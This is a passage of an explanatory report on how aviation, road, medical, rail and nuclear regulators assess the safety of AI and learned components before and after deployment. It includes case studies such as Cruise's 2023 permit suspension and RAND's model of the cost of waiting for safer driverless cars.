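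The machine also has to work without a person's general understanding. In San Francisco in 2023, a Cruise car that hit a pedestrian stopped at first, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but a human driver would very probably have realised that someone was under the car.

Designers can often divide the work by how quickly someone has to decide. Volvo's emergency braking would have been better placed than any operator to act in the last second before the Tempe crash, but people are still better at noticing that a whole fleet has trouble with pedestrians who push bicycles. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) proposes a similar role for people in air traffic control, where experienced controllers with technical training would continually test the AI system, compare its errors across sectors of airspace and decide in which situations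 colleagues should use it. They would have hours or days to make these decisions, and would need the power to withdraw the system from service.

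## What must be shown before deployment, industry by industry

Industries disagree about who should judge the evidence that a system is safe, and how much of that evidence can wait until the system is in use. An airliner's flight software needs a government's approval before the plane carries passengers, while US federal law requires only the maker's declaration for a driverless car.

### What "before deployment" can mean

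In aviation, a manufacturer usually shows the FAA or EASA a finished design, the authority certifies it, and every aircraft of that type must then match it. American carmakers instead declare that their vehicles meet the safety standards, and the government checks afterwards. California gives driverless taxi companies permits in stages, starting with tests that keep a driver on board and ending with paying passengers and no driver. Makers of medical software can get approval for a plan of future changes along with the product, and may then retrain the software under that plan without seeking approval again.

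A company under any of these arrangements can truthfully say that it met every requirement before deployment, but its evidence may be a signature or several years of audits.

### A small safety case

Many regulators and standards bodies now ask for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three elements. A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false, *evidence* establishes a fact, as a test result does, and an *argument* explains why the evidence supports the claim.

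Suppose a company wants to run a driverless shuttle at 15 km/h on a private road between two factory buildings. A learned detector searches camera images for people, and a separate laser scanner applies the brakes if anything solid comes within 5 metres. The company's main claim is that the shuttle will hit someone standing in its path less than once in 100,000 hours. It divides this claim into four smaller ones.

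| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Someone stands in the shuttle's path about once in ten hours | The road will stay as busy as it is now | 2,000 hours of video from the road |
| The detector misses fewer than 1 in 100 of these people | A worse detector would probably have missed someone in the trials | 300 trials with dummies in varied clothes and light, without a miss |
| The scanner misses fewer than 1 in 100 of the people the detector misses | The scanner has its own sensor, computer and power supply | 300 trials with the detector switched off, without a miss |
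| The shuttle stops in time once the scanner reacts | It stops in less than the scanner's range | Brake tests that gave a stopping distance of 3.7 metres |

Multiplying the first three figures gives 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one collision in 100,000 hours, which just meets the limit. Each set of trials supports its claim with 95 percent confidence, so the company can be only about 90 percent confident that both claims hold. A separate part of the case must cover people who step out too close for any shuttle to stop.

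A good reviewer would challenge the third claim. The trials show how often the scanner misses ordinary dummies, but the claim is about people whom the detector has already missed. A dark, wet coat reflects little laser light and is also hard to see on camera. If the scanner missed 5 percent of the people the detector missed, the shuttle would hit someone five times as often as the limit allows. The company could run more trials with wet clothing or add a radar. It could also operate only in dry weather, but then it would have to rewrite the main claim and show who keeps the shuttle indoors when it rains.

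Laying out the argument also shows which tests to repeat after a change. A new version of the detector would undermine the evidence for the second claim and possibly the third, but the brake tests would still be valid. Lee and colleagues point out that traditional safety cases assume a well-specified system that stays the same after approval. Some AI products depend on a model that another company can change without notice, and then nobody may know that the tests need repeating.

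The people who write a safety case should decide in advance what happens if the evidence falls short. In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) tried this on the design of part of a wing. A program written by AI generated the shape and passed all 23 automatic checks. The calculated stresses also looked good, but some lacked the planned evidence that a finer calculation would give the same answer. Under Tan's rules, those results therefore went to an engineer for judgement instead of being passed.

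Safety cases can also fail badly. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors and had missed the dangers that led to the fire. The people preparing it had assumed that an aircraft with some 30 years of service must be safe, so they treated the safety case as paperwork. A company that has already decided to launch a product may treat its own safety case the same way, so the reviewer should be independent.

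### Aviation: rules still in draft

EASA is writing general rules first and will adapt them to particular uses later. Its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, came out in November 2025. According to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025), the proposal covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. It applies to systems that assist people or work with them. The comment period closed in March 2026, and Ryan reported on 10 September that EASA had not yet published its responses.

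The second proposal, which EASA planned for 2026, had not appeared by then either. It will adapt the general framework to individual areas of aviation. The agency's terms of reference, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, include areas that the AI Act does not list, such as aerodromes.

EASA's June 2026 draft guidance, Concept Paper Issue 3, covers more technology than the proposed rules. Besides machines that operate with nobody present, it now covers reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) and symbolic AI (reasoning with explicit rules and concepts). The paper completes the guidance planned under EASA's current roadmap, but it is not law.

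Companies can already apply, because EASA sets special conditions for individual projects. According to *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, EASA will at first accept only components that finish learning before they enter service, and none at assurance level A or B. An applicant can't argue for a lower level on the grounds that the network is a small part of a larger system. If the company later changes the computer that runs the network, it must work out which evidence to produce again.

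In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA suggested that an AI tool used by an approved organisation may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify its output.

The FAA has started from individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe how Collins Aerospace, Cofer's employer, proposed a small neural network that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, to replace a program that needed much more computing power. Collins chose this application because bad advice would do little harm, and it falls under level D. The company described the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results. The FAA then agreed on what evidence Collins could use to show that such a network meets the existing rules, but it has not certified a product through that agreement.

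The FAA acknowledges on its web page *Technical Discipline* that traditional design assurance is not enough for systems of this kind. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US Department of Transportation's library, recommends new standards and certification processes for AI. The FAA has not yet proposed general rules of that sort. Its list of draft aircraft-certification policies, *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment*, was empty on 28 September 2026, though the agency may be working on drafts it has not released.

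Both authorities hope that industry will supply a common standard. A joint committee of EUROCAE, a European standards body, and SAE International has been drafting one since 2019, as ED-324 and ARP6983. An earlier version of EUROCAE's page for the committee gave a publication target of 31 December 2025. By August 2025 the target had slipped to June 2026, as SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December 2026, with supporting guidance due in June 2027.

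When it appears, the standard will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on guidance for A and B. Bezzecchi and colleagues also report that the draft concentrates on how engineers develop a network, while the FAA would rather see measurements of the finished network as evidence, such as its expected error, how much its output changes when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover all valid inputs.

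Testing reaches its practical limit close to the boundary between levels B and C. On airliners, level C normally applies to failures that may occur no more than once in 100,000 flight hours. By the 3 / *p* rule, 300,000 hours without a failure would support that figure, and a hundred aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year could complete them in one year. Level B applies to failures limited to one in 10 million hours, so the same hundred aircraft would need a century to complete the required 30 million hours.

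### Has anyone certified a learned component for flight?

The leading candidate is a system that finds other aircraft in camera images and alerts the pilot. The Swiss company Daedalean developed PilotEye, the version for aeroplanes, with the American manufacturer Avidyne, and another version for helicopters. AIN's *Situational intelligence certifiable AI empowering pilots* (June 2025) reported that the FAA and EASA were jointly examining the systems at level C. They had finished two of four audits, and Daedalean expected certification by the end of the year.

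In October 2025 AOPA, the American association of aircraft owners and pilots, wrote that nobody had yet certified a safety-critical AI system for civil aviation. CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper* reports that Guillaume Soudain, who manages EASA's AI programme, said a traffic-detection system might be certified early in 2026.

As of October 2026, neither the regulators nor Daedalean appears to have announced a certification. In January the defence manufacturer Destinus (2026) bought Daedalean for 180 million Swiss francs. Its press release calls Daedalean's technology "certified" in a general description of the company, but names no certificate, aircraft or authority. Destinus plans to continue the civil work while using the technology in interceptors and cruise missiles, so the delay may have commercial as well as technical causes.

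### Roads: a signature or an approval

Since 1966, American carmakers have certified their own vehicles. Federal standards cover things like brakes, lights and airbags, but not a computer's ability to drive. A company can therefore put driving software into a conventional car without federal approval. A vehicle that doesn't meet a standard, perhaps because it has no steering wheel, may need an exemption. Exemptions have traditionally covered up to 2,500 vehicles a year for each manufacturer. NHTSA can investigate a defect after deployment and order a recall.

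US states decide who may operate driverless cars on their roads. California requires a company to test its cars and certify that it considers them safe, so the state's permits depend partly on the company's own judgement. A 2025 Texas law requires commercial operators to get authorisation from the state, which grants it largely on the basis of the operators' own statements.

Europe, Japan and many other countries use *type approval*. An authority, or a technical service working for it, examines a vehicle model before the manufacturer may sell it, and other countries that apply the same United Nations regulation accept the result. Germany's motor transport authority approved Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot in December 2021 under the UN regulation on automated lane keeping. An amendment later raised that regulation's speed limit from 60 to 130 km/h. Under a separate UN regulation, manufacturers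 need an approved process for managing software updates, and they must return to the authority if an update affects anything it approved.

UNECE has also drafted a much broader regulation on automated driving systems. Its working party on automated vehicles endorsed the text in January 2026 and sent it to the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations for a vote in June. Countries have about six months to object after a vote, so manufacturers could not use it before about the start of 2027. The regulation would require an audit of the company's safety management, a safety case, tests on tracks and roads, and reports from cars in service. The system would have to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. UNECE prepared a parallel version for countries such as the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles.

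Developers can use two voluntary standards to prepare such evidence. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the industry's existing safety standards to learned components. It covers how engineers set safety requirements for a network, choose its data, and argue that the remaining errors are acceptable. UL 4600, first published in 2020, calls for a safety case for the whole vehicle and lists the topics it must cover, including maintenance, cybersecurity and road users who behave unpredictably. Neither standard sets a minimum level of driving performance. A company can follow UL 4600 and still choose a risk target that many people would reject, but an independent assessor can see which target it chose.

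### How Cruise lost its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, got its permission in stages. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) allowed it to test cars without drivers in 2020 and gave it a deployment permit in 2021. In June 2022 the state's Public Utilities Commission let it charge for driverless rides in parts of San Francisco at night. In August 2023 the commission voted three to one to allow paid rides across the city at all hours. A week later a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the DMV asked the company to halve its fleet.

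On 2 October 2023 a Cruise car hit a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, stopped, and then dragged her. Cruise later explained that the software had classified the crash as a side impact, and that it was designed to pull over after one.

Cruise staff met DMV officials the next day. The DMV said the staff showed a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the department did not receive the full video until ten days after the meeting. Cruise said it had played the whole video. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that poor internet connections had probably disrupted the video in some meetings with officials, and that staff who knew about the dragging had failed to point it out.

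On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and deployment. It found that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations across the United States, and it then recalled 950 cars to change their software. In 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty over incomplete crash reports. It also admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report, and paid a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

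The state could stop the service by sending Cruise a letter. Stopping it would have been much harder if Cruise had sold the cars to thousands of private owners. But driverless cars with the same software stayed on the road for more than three weeks after the crash, partly because officials did not know what had happened. Staged permits limit how many people a company exposes to an unknown fault, but they work well only if the company reports what it learns at each stage, including anything that might lead the state to withdraw its permit.

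### Medicine: approving changes in advance

Most AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through *clearance*, in which the manufacturer shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. High-risk devices need approval, which requires stronger evidence that they are safe and effective. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk can take a third route, called De Novo.

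In 2018, regulators used the De Novo route to authorise IDx-DR, a device that screens photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes and makes decisions by itself. Abràmoff and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 patients at ten primary care sites and set targets beforehand. The system had to detect more than 85 percent of patients with the disease and correctly clear more than 82.5 percent of the others. It detected about 87 percent and cleared about 91 percent. The confidence interval for the detection rate went down to about 82 percent, so the true rate could be slightly below the target.

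Few devices have been tested in such a trial. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker et al., 2025) examined public summaries for 903 devices. Only about 56 percent reported a clinical performance study, and very few of those studies were randomised. The summaries may leave out evidence that the FDA saw, but hospitals choosing between products cannot check unpublished evidence.

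A manufacturer that retrains the model in a cleared device might need to submit another application to the FDA. In 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to accept *predetermined change control plans*, and the agency issued final guidance for AI software in December 2024. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will carry out and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, provided that it follows the plan and the device keeps its intended use.

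Suppose a company sells software that looks for bleeding on brain scans. Its plan for updates might allow it to retrain the network each year with scans from new machines and release the new version if it passes a test on a protected set of scans. If the original application covered only adults, the company would need a new application to extend the software to children.

If the plan allowed each version to detect 1 percentage point fewer bleeds than the one before, ten updates could reduce sensitivity from 92 to 82 percent without breaking the rule. The company should therefore compare every version with the one the FDA first authorised. Frequent updates also make it more likely that a poor version will pass by chance. If a version that is slightly too poor has a 5 percent chance of passing, and ten such versions are tested independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰,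 or about 40 percent.

### Rail and nuclear: mostly outside the safety function

Railways and nuclear plants have used automatic protection for decades, but regulators have little experience with learned components in that role. IEC 61508, the general standard that influenced both industries' rules, lists AI for correcting faults as "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. The entry is about software that diagnoses and repairs faults and predates modern neural networks, but many engineers treat it as a warning against learned components in general.

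ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, puts an AI component in Class I if engineers can meet existing safety standards with it, in Class II if they can make up for the gaps with other measures, and in Class III if no known measures are sufficient. An AI speed controller with a conventional limiter might fall into Class II, because engineers can verify the limiter. The report offers guidance, so a railway cannot get approval simply by assigning its product to a class.

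Under European Union law, a railway that makes a significant safety-related change must have an independent body assess how it dealt with the risks. The railway can show that a risk is acceptable by following an established code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one already in use, or by estimating the risk directly. A learned obstacle detector has no established code and few, if any, comparable systems in service, which leaves a direct estimate. If a failure could lead directly to a catastrophe, the usual target is one failure in a billion operating hours. The railway then has the same difficulty as an aircraft manufacturer, unless conventional signalling or brakes limit what the detector's mistakes can do.

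Railways can more easily use learned components to find damaged track in images that an inspector will check than to run driverless trains on open lines, which are a subject of research. In the German project safe.trAIn, Siemens and its partners worked on how to show that learned obstacle detection for regional trains is safe.

British nuclear operators must write safety cases for their plants, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation examines. In 2024, it and its American and Canadian counterparts published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*. The three regulators say that developers should take more care the worse the AI's failure could be and the more autonomy it has. They do not prohibit AI, but they offer no standard route for approving it in a reactor's protection system.

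No operating reactor is publicly known to depend on a learned component for emergency shutdown. The uses that operators announce are much less critical. In 2024, for instance, PG&E introduced AI at its Diablo Canyon plant in California to help staff search technical documents. A wrong answer could still mislead a maintenance engineer, but plant procedures and other people could catch the mistake before it affected the reactor.

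American nuclear operators may change a plant without asking the Nuclear Regulatory Commission first if the change meets criteria in the regulations, such as causing no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood of an accident. An operator would struggle to show this for a learned component whose failure rate nobody knows.

### The AI Act's revised dates

The European Union has postponed its requirements for high-risk AI systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the AI Act lists separately, including safety components in managing road traffic and supplying electricity, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by European safety law. The original dates were in August 2026 and August 2027.

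As adopted in 2024, the Act applies its high-risk requirements directly to some of those products, including medical devices that need an outside assessment. Cars, trains and aircraft come under the requirements only through the rules that the European Commission writes for each sector. An aircraft manufacturer's duties will therefore depend on the aviation rules and their own dates, not on 2 August 2028.

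Systems already on the market before the relevant date are generally exempt from the requirements until their design changes significantly. This means hospitals do not have to replace every existing product at once, but it gives manufacturers a reason to keep an old design when a new one would be safer. The Act reduces this problem for systems that continue to learn. If the provider specified a change at the first assessment, making it later does not require another assessment, much as under an American change control plan.

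### Who decides and who can stop the machine

| Industry | Who decides | On what evidence | How updates are handled | Who can stop operation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | FAA, EASA or another national authority | Safety analysis, development records and tests; case-specific evidence for learned components | The company analyses the effect; significant changes need approval | The authority can ground a type; airlines can stop flying it |
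| Cars, United States | The manufacturer; states may require permits | The maker's declaration and whatever a state asks for | The company can usually install them without federal approval | NHTSA through recalls; states through permits; the fleet operator |
| Cars, UN rules | A national approval authority | Tests, audits and documents | An approved update process; changes to approved features go back to the authority | The authority can withdraw approval or require a remedy |
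| Medical devices, United States | FDA | Equivalence to an existing device, or clinical and technical evidence | A new application if significant, unless an authorised plan covers the change | FDA through recalls; the manufacturer; the hospital |
| Rail, European Union | The EU rail agency or a national authority, with independent assessors | Risk assessment and compliance with technical standards | The railway assesses whether the change is significant | The national safety authority; the railway |
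| Nuclear, United States and Britain | The national nuclear regulator | Safety analysis; in Britain, a safety case | Minor changes under set criteria; others need the regulator's agreement | The regulator; the operator, who must shut down outside safe limits |

The claim that industries demand mastery before deployment is most accurate for reactor shutdown systems and airliner flight controls, but regulators enforce that demand mainly by keeping learned components out. There is no agreement yet on what evidence would justify a learned component at aviation's level A, so a company that wants to build one has no test it could pass to get it approved.

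Approval before deployment is only as good as the analysis behind it. The FAA required evidence that the Boeing 737 MAX was safe before certifying it to carry passengers, but it relied on Boeing employees for much of the assessment, and the evidence included a wrong assumption about how pilots would react. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* notes that engineers must show how a learned system copes with failed equipment and degraded sensor data as well as normal operation. The MAX shows why they should also have to show how the system copes when its users react in unexpected ways.

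Medical regulators require less understanding of a system than aviation authorities do. The FDA can authorise a network based on its results in a stated use, even if nobody can explain its weights. The authorisation covers only that use, and a doctor often makes the final decision. A hospital gets evidence about performance, which may be good or thin, but seldom the detailed account of behaviour that an aircraft engineer would want.

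The claim that industries require mastery before deployment is weakest on American roads. Companies have tested their cars extensively before removing the driver, and some publish safety cases, but federal law requires neither. Waymo gathered its most convincing safety evidence by carrying passengers. The public has partial control in place of full mastery. A taxi company can keep its cars to certain streets, watch them remotely and withdraw them all at once. A state with a permit system can force it to do so, usually after someone has been hurt.

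## Whether outperforming people should be enough

A regulator who demands more evidence may be holding back a machine that is already safer than the people it would replace. Advocates of early deployment raise this objection to the demand for mastery, and their argument has three premises:

1. The system causes less harm than current practice does.
2. Every year without it therefore costs lives.
3. Mastery adds delay and brings no comparable benefit.

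If all three are true, waiting is hard to defend. They are more plausible for some machines than for others.

### RAND's estimate of the cost of waiting

*The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), a RAND report, compares a policy that lets consumers use driverless cars once the cars are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with policies that wait until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

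Their model does not forecast anything. As RAND explains, users supply their own assumptions about how fast driverless cars will spread and improve, and the model estimates yearly deaths with and without the cars. In simplified form, the deaths in a given year are

*M* × [(1 − *s*) × *h* + *s* × *a*]

where *M* is the total distance driven, *s* is the driverless share of it, and *h* and *a* are the death rates per mile of human drivers and driverless cars.

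Kalra and Groves tested 500 combinations of assumptions. Over 15 years, early release saved more lives than waiting "in nearly all conditions", according to the passage quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*. Over 30 years, waiting led at best to a similar number of deaths, and in some cases to more than half a million additional deaths. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios in detail.

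| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release | 10% better than the average driver | Nearly perfect |
| About 90% better than people | By 2035 | From the start |
| Cars drive 80% of all miles | After 40 years | After 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In a rough calculation, early release saves more lives almost entirely because it puts more very safe cars on the road in later years. The calculation assumes that 37,000 people a year would die without driverless cars, and that adoption and safety rise in straight lines between RAND's dates. Early release then saves about 777,000 lives by 2070 and late release about 400,000, a ratio close to that between RAND's own figures. Only 7 percent of the lives saved by early release are saved in the first 15 years, while the cars are still improving.

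The case for releasing mediocre cars therefore depends on whether doing so helps to produce good ones. RAND argues that it would, because learning algorithms improve with experience of different roads and weather, and small test fleets gain that experience slowly.

### How RAND's assumptions look now

Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020. In 2026 Waymo's are taxis in a handful of cities, and their total mileage to date is less than 0.01 percent of what Americans drive in a year. Waymo reports that they have 82 percent fewer injury crashes than human drivers. RAND's model counts deaths rather than injury crashes, but the figure suggests that a company can get close to "nearly perfect" with a small fleet. Waymo needed public roads to do this, but it did not need to put millions of customers in cars that drove barely better than they did.

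Adoption has been much slower than in the early-release scenario, but strict safety rules can't be the main reason. American federal law never required driverless cars to be nearly perfect, or even better than people, so a lower threshold would not have helped much.

Kalra herself did not recommend releasing cars as soon as they beat the average driver. She thought the right answer probably lay somewhere between the two policies, and warned that a backlash after one crash could "grind the industry to a halt". Her warning has partly come true, as single crashes led to the end of Uber's and Cruise's programmes, although other companies carried on.

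The rough calculation can include a backlash. If one soon after launch set everything back by 20 years, early release would save about 278,000 lives by 2070 instead of 777,000. Spending five more years on assurance before launch would mean about 133,000 more deaths. That is a terrible loss, but the delay would be justified if the extra work lowered the chance of the backlash by more than 27 percentage points. Nobody knows what that chance is, so the calculation shows only that either releasing early or waiting could save more lives.

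The more serious limitation is that the cars in all of RAND's policies are safer than people from the day of release, so the results don't apply to a car whose safety is unknown. Confirming a death rate 10 percent below the human one would take roughly 50 billion miles of driving by the method in Kalra's earlier report with Paddock, so no company could show before release that its cars had met the 10 percent threshold. Kalra acknowledged this gap and asked how anyone would know that cars had reached a given level of safety before they were in wide use.

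RAND also disclosed that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, which develops driverless vehicles, and had worked on Google's driverless car. RAND said that neither he nor his employers influenced the report, which was peer reviewed.

### Safer than which driver?

The average crash rate includes drivers who are drunk, exhausted or looking at a phone. Suppose that drunk drivers cover 2 percent of all miles and cause 30 percent of fatal crashes. Everyone else then causes 70 percent of fatal crashes over 98 percent of the miles, so their fatal crash rate is about 71 percent of the average. A car with a fatal crash rate 10 percent below the average would therefore have a rate about 26 percent higher than that of sober drivers.

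Whether this car saves lives depends on whose journeys it replaces. A drunk driver who takes it home is far safer, because drunk drivers in this example crash at 15 times the average rate, but a careful driver who switches to it is less safe. Waymo researchers Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, which lists the particular places and conditions in which each service drives among the reasons these systems are unusually hard to evaluate.

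A higher baseline is not always the right one. If a driverless taxi at 2 am would realistically replace a tired driver, comparing it with an alert one would keep a machine that saves lives off the road. But a manufacturer that sells a driverless car to everybody can't defend it by saying that it drives better than the worst drivers.

The baseline matters even more where people already do well. Suppose that errors by airline crews cause one catastrophe in 10 million flight hours. A perfect machine could prevent only that one. If there is a 1 percent chance that the machine has an undiscovered flaw that causes a catastrophe once in 100,000 hours, that possibility adds an average of one catastrophe in 10 million hours, which cancels the benefit. On the road, the same risk would hardly matter. Garmin's Emergency Autoland is the opposite case, because its baseline is a pilot who can no longer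 fly.

### The same mistake in every car

In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that was being towed backwards at an angle. A few minutes later, another Waymo car running the same software hit the same truck. Nobody was hurt. Waymo changed the software and later recalled its fleet.

An average hides this kind of risk. Suppose human drivers in a country kill 1,000 people a year. An automated fleet would kill 500 in ordinary crashes, but each year there would also be a 1 percent chance that a shared fault kills 10,000 more before anyone can stop the cars. The expected total is 600 deaths a year, 40 percent fewer than with human drivers. In nearly every year, though, only 500 people would die, so the record would overstate the benefit.

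Suppose the chance of the shared fault is 10 percent a year instead of 1 percent. The fleet would then kill an average of 1,500 people a year, which is worse than the drivers it replaced, yet there would be a 59 percent chance that the fault would not appear in the first five years. Nobody could tell the two fleets apart from crash statistics before the fault occurred, but engineering evidence might make it possible. It could show, for example, that new software reaches a hundred cars before it reaches a million, and that a separate system can stop the cars if the main one malfunctions. The claim that mastery brings no comparable benefit is weakest in cases like this.

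### Sixty accidents prevented, fifteen caused

Suppose a region has 100 serious accidents a year, each with one victim. An automatic system would prevent 60 of them and cause 15 new ones. The region would then have 55 accidents a year, 45 fewer than before.

The table gives one possible distribution of injuries. Forty people are hurt with or without the system. Sixty escape injury because of the system and will never know it, while fifteen others are hurt because of it. Who those fifteen are doesn't change the total, but it may matter a great deal to how people judge the system.

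| Victims | Before | Prevented | Newly caused | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in cars | 80 | 55 | 3 | 28 |
| Pedestrians | 20 | 5 | 12 | 27 |
| Total | 100 | 60 | 15 | 55 |

Car occupants are 65 percent safer, and pedestrians are 35 percent worse off. Someone who both drives and walks might accept the change, since their overall risk probably falls, but a person who cannot afford a car takes on extra risk so that others can travel more safely.

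A strict consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, would still install the system, because without it 45 more people would be injured each year, and their injuries matter even though nobody can say who they would be. Opponents hold that a company is more responsible for harm it causes than for harm it fails to prevent, and that it needs a justification that the people put at risk could accept. In practice, both sides should want the company to find out why the system injures pedestrians, because fixing that fault would keep the benefit and remove most of the objection.

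Airbags are a similar case. NHTSA estimates that frontal airbags have saved tens of thousands of lives in the United States, but that they also killed more than 290 people in low-speed crashes between 1990 and 2008. Most of the passengers killed were children. Engineers worked out that the bags inflated too forcefully for people sitting close to them, and manufacturers made them inflate less forcefully. About nine in ten of the deaths were in vehicles built before 1998. If nobody had understood the cause, the choice would have been to accept the deaths or give up airbags.

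### When the old practice is no longer there

People may not be able to return quickly to the old way of doing things after a system is deployed, which would make early deployment riskier. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that had begun to use software to spot growths in the bowel. In examinations without the software, doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 percent of patients before its introduction and in 22.4 percent afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes at the centres may explain some of the decline.

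Suppose the region with 100 accidents a year uses the system for ten years and then has to withdraw it. By then people are out of practice and have 150 accidents a year for three years. The system prevents 450 accidents and the return to manual work adds 150, so early deployment still prevents 300 accidents overall. Lost skill alone therefore does not refute the case for early deployment. It matters most when the system fails early or when retraining takes long, as it would for radiologists or air traffic controllers. A company can limit the loss of skill by keeping some people in practice, but that uses up part of the staff time it hoped to save.

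### Drugs that nobody can explain

The best argument against requiring understanding comes from medicine. Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, made it in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone discovered how it worked, and they have used lithium for bipolar disorder for decades without a settled explanation, but they had good evidence that both drugs helped. London argues that learned systems should be held to the same standard, and that regulators should require proof that a system is accurate and reliable in a specified task rather than an explanation of how it works.

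Explanations can also mislead doctors. In the 1980s many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. The reasoning seemed sound at the time. When researchers tested two of these drugs in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 63 of the 755 patients who took them died, compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo. An earlier trial would have served patients better than this reasoning did, even if nobody could have explained the result.

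London's argument refutes the view that engineers must explain a mechanism before anyone may use it. It is a weaker argument for treating a learned controller like a drug, because of how medicine makes drugs whose mechanisms are unexplained tolerable.

Drug researchers start with small doses and increase them in steps, and harm usually grows with the dose. A regulator then approves particular doses for a particular illness. A neural network has no comparable scale. An image can be altered too slightly for people to see and still reverse the network's answer, and a self-driving car has to handle whatever appears on the street.

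A doctor can monitor a patient and stop the treatment if it causes harm, although rare effects may take years to emerge. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004, five years after its approval, when a trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Still, a patient who develops a rash usually has time to stop taking the tablets, whereas an automatic flight controller that fails may leave no time for anyone to intervene.

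Human bodies work much the same from one year to the next, but the environments of decision systems change, as when hospitals replace scanners or cities rebuild junctions. Using a prediction can also change the conditions that made it accurate. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes models trained to predict which pneumonia patients would die. One, made of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowered the risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care. If doctors had used the prediction to send such patients home, it would have become false. The researchers suspected that a more accurate neural network had learned the same pattern, and they decided against using the network on patients because nobody could check what else it had learned.

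Old evidence about aspirin still applies because the molecule is the same one doctors prescribed a century ago, but a software company may release several versions of its product during a single trial, so the results may not apply to the latest version.

London could rightly reply that a proper trial of the decision to send patients home would also have exposed the asthma problem. But a trial would have exposed it only after patients came to harm, whereas the readable model revealed it from the records.

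Trials also cannot rule out rare harms. If 3,000 patients take a drug and none has a certain side effect, the trial rules out only rates above about one in 1,000. Patients may accept that uncertainty because they are ill, stand to benefit and have given their consent, whereas a pedestrian has not agreed to take part in a driverless car's trial.

The analogy fits breast screening software fairly well if hospitals use the tested version for the tested purpose, keep a radiologist involved and count the missed cancers. It fits an airliner's flight controls badly because no trial could be long enough.

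### Pilots whose brains nobody can inspect

Regulators license pilots based on examinations, medical checks, flying hours and test flights with an examiner. Nobody traces a pilot's decisions to individual brain cells, so it may seem unfair to demand more of a neural network.

The tests alone could not justify the trust passengers place in pilots. A new American airline pilot normally needs 1,500 hours of flight experience. By the 3 / *p* rule, 1,500 hours without an accident support only a claim of fewer than one accident in 500 hours. The rest of the confidence comes from everyone's lifetime of experience of how human abilities carry over from one situation to another. A candidate who breaks off a landing because of a van on the runway will surely do the same for a cow, even though no examiner has tested it.

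A network that stops for every van in a test may have learned to look for wheels rather than vans. Passing the test is therefore weaker evidence of competence for a network than for a person, so giving both the same test does not treat them equally in any useful sense.

Human pilots aren't fully understood either. In March 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot who had concealed his illness from his employer locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. People also share faults, as copies of the same software do. Without a visible horizon, most pilots will misjudge which way is up if they rely on their senses.

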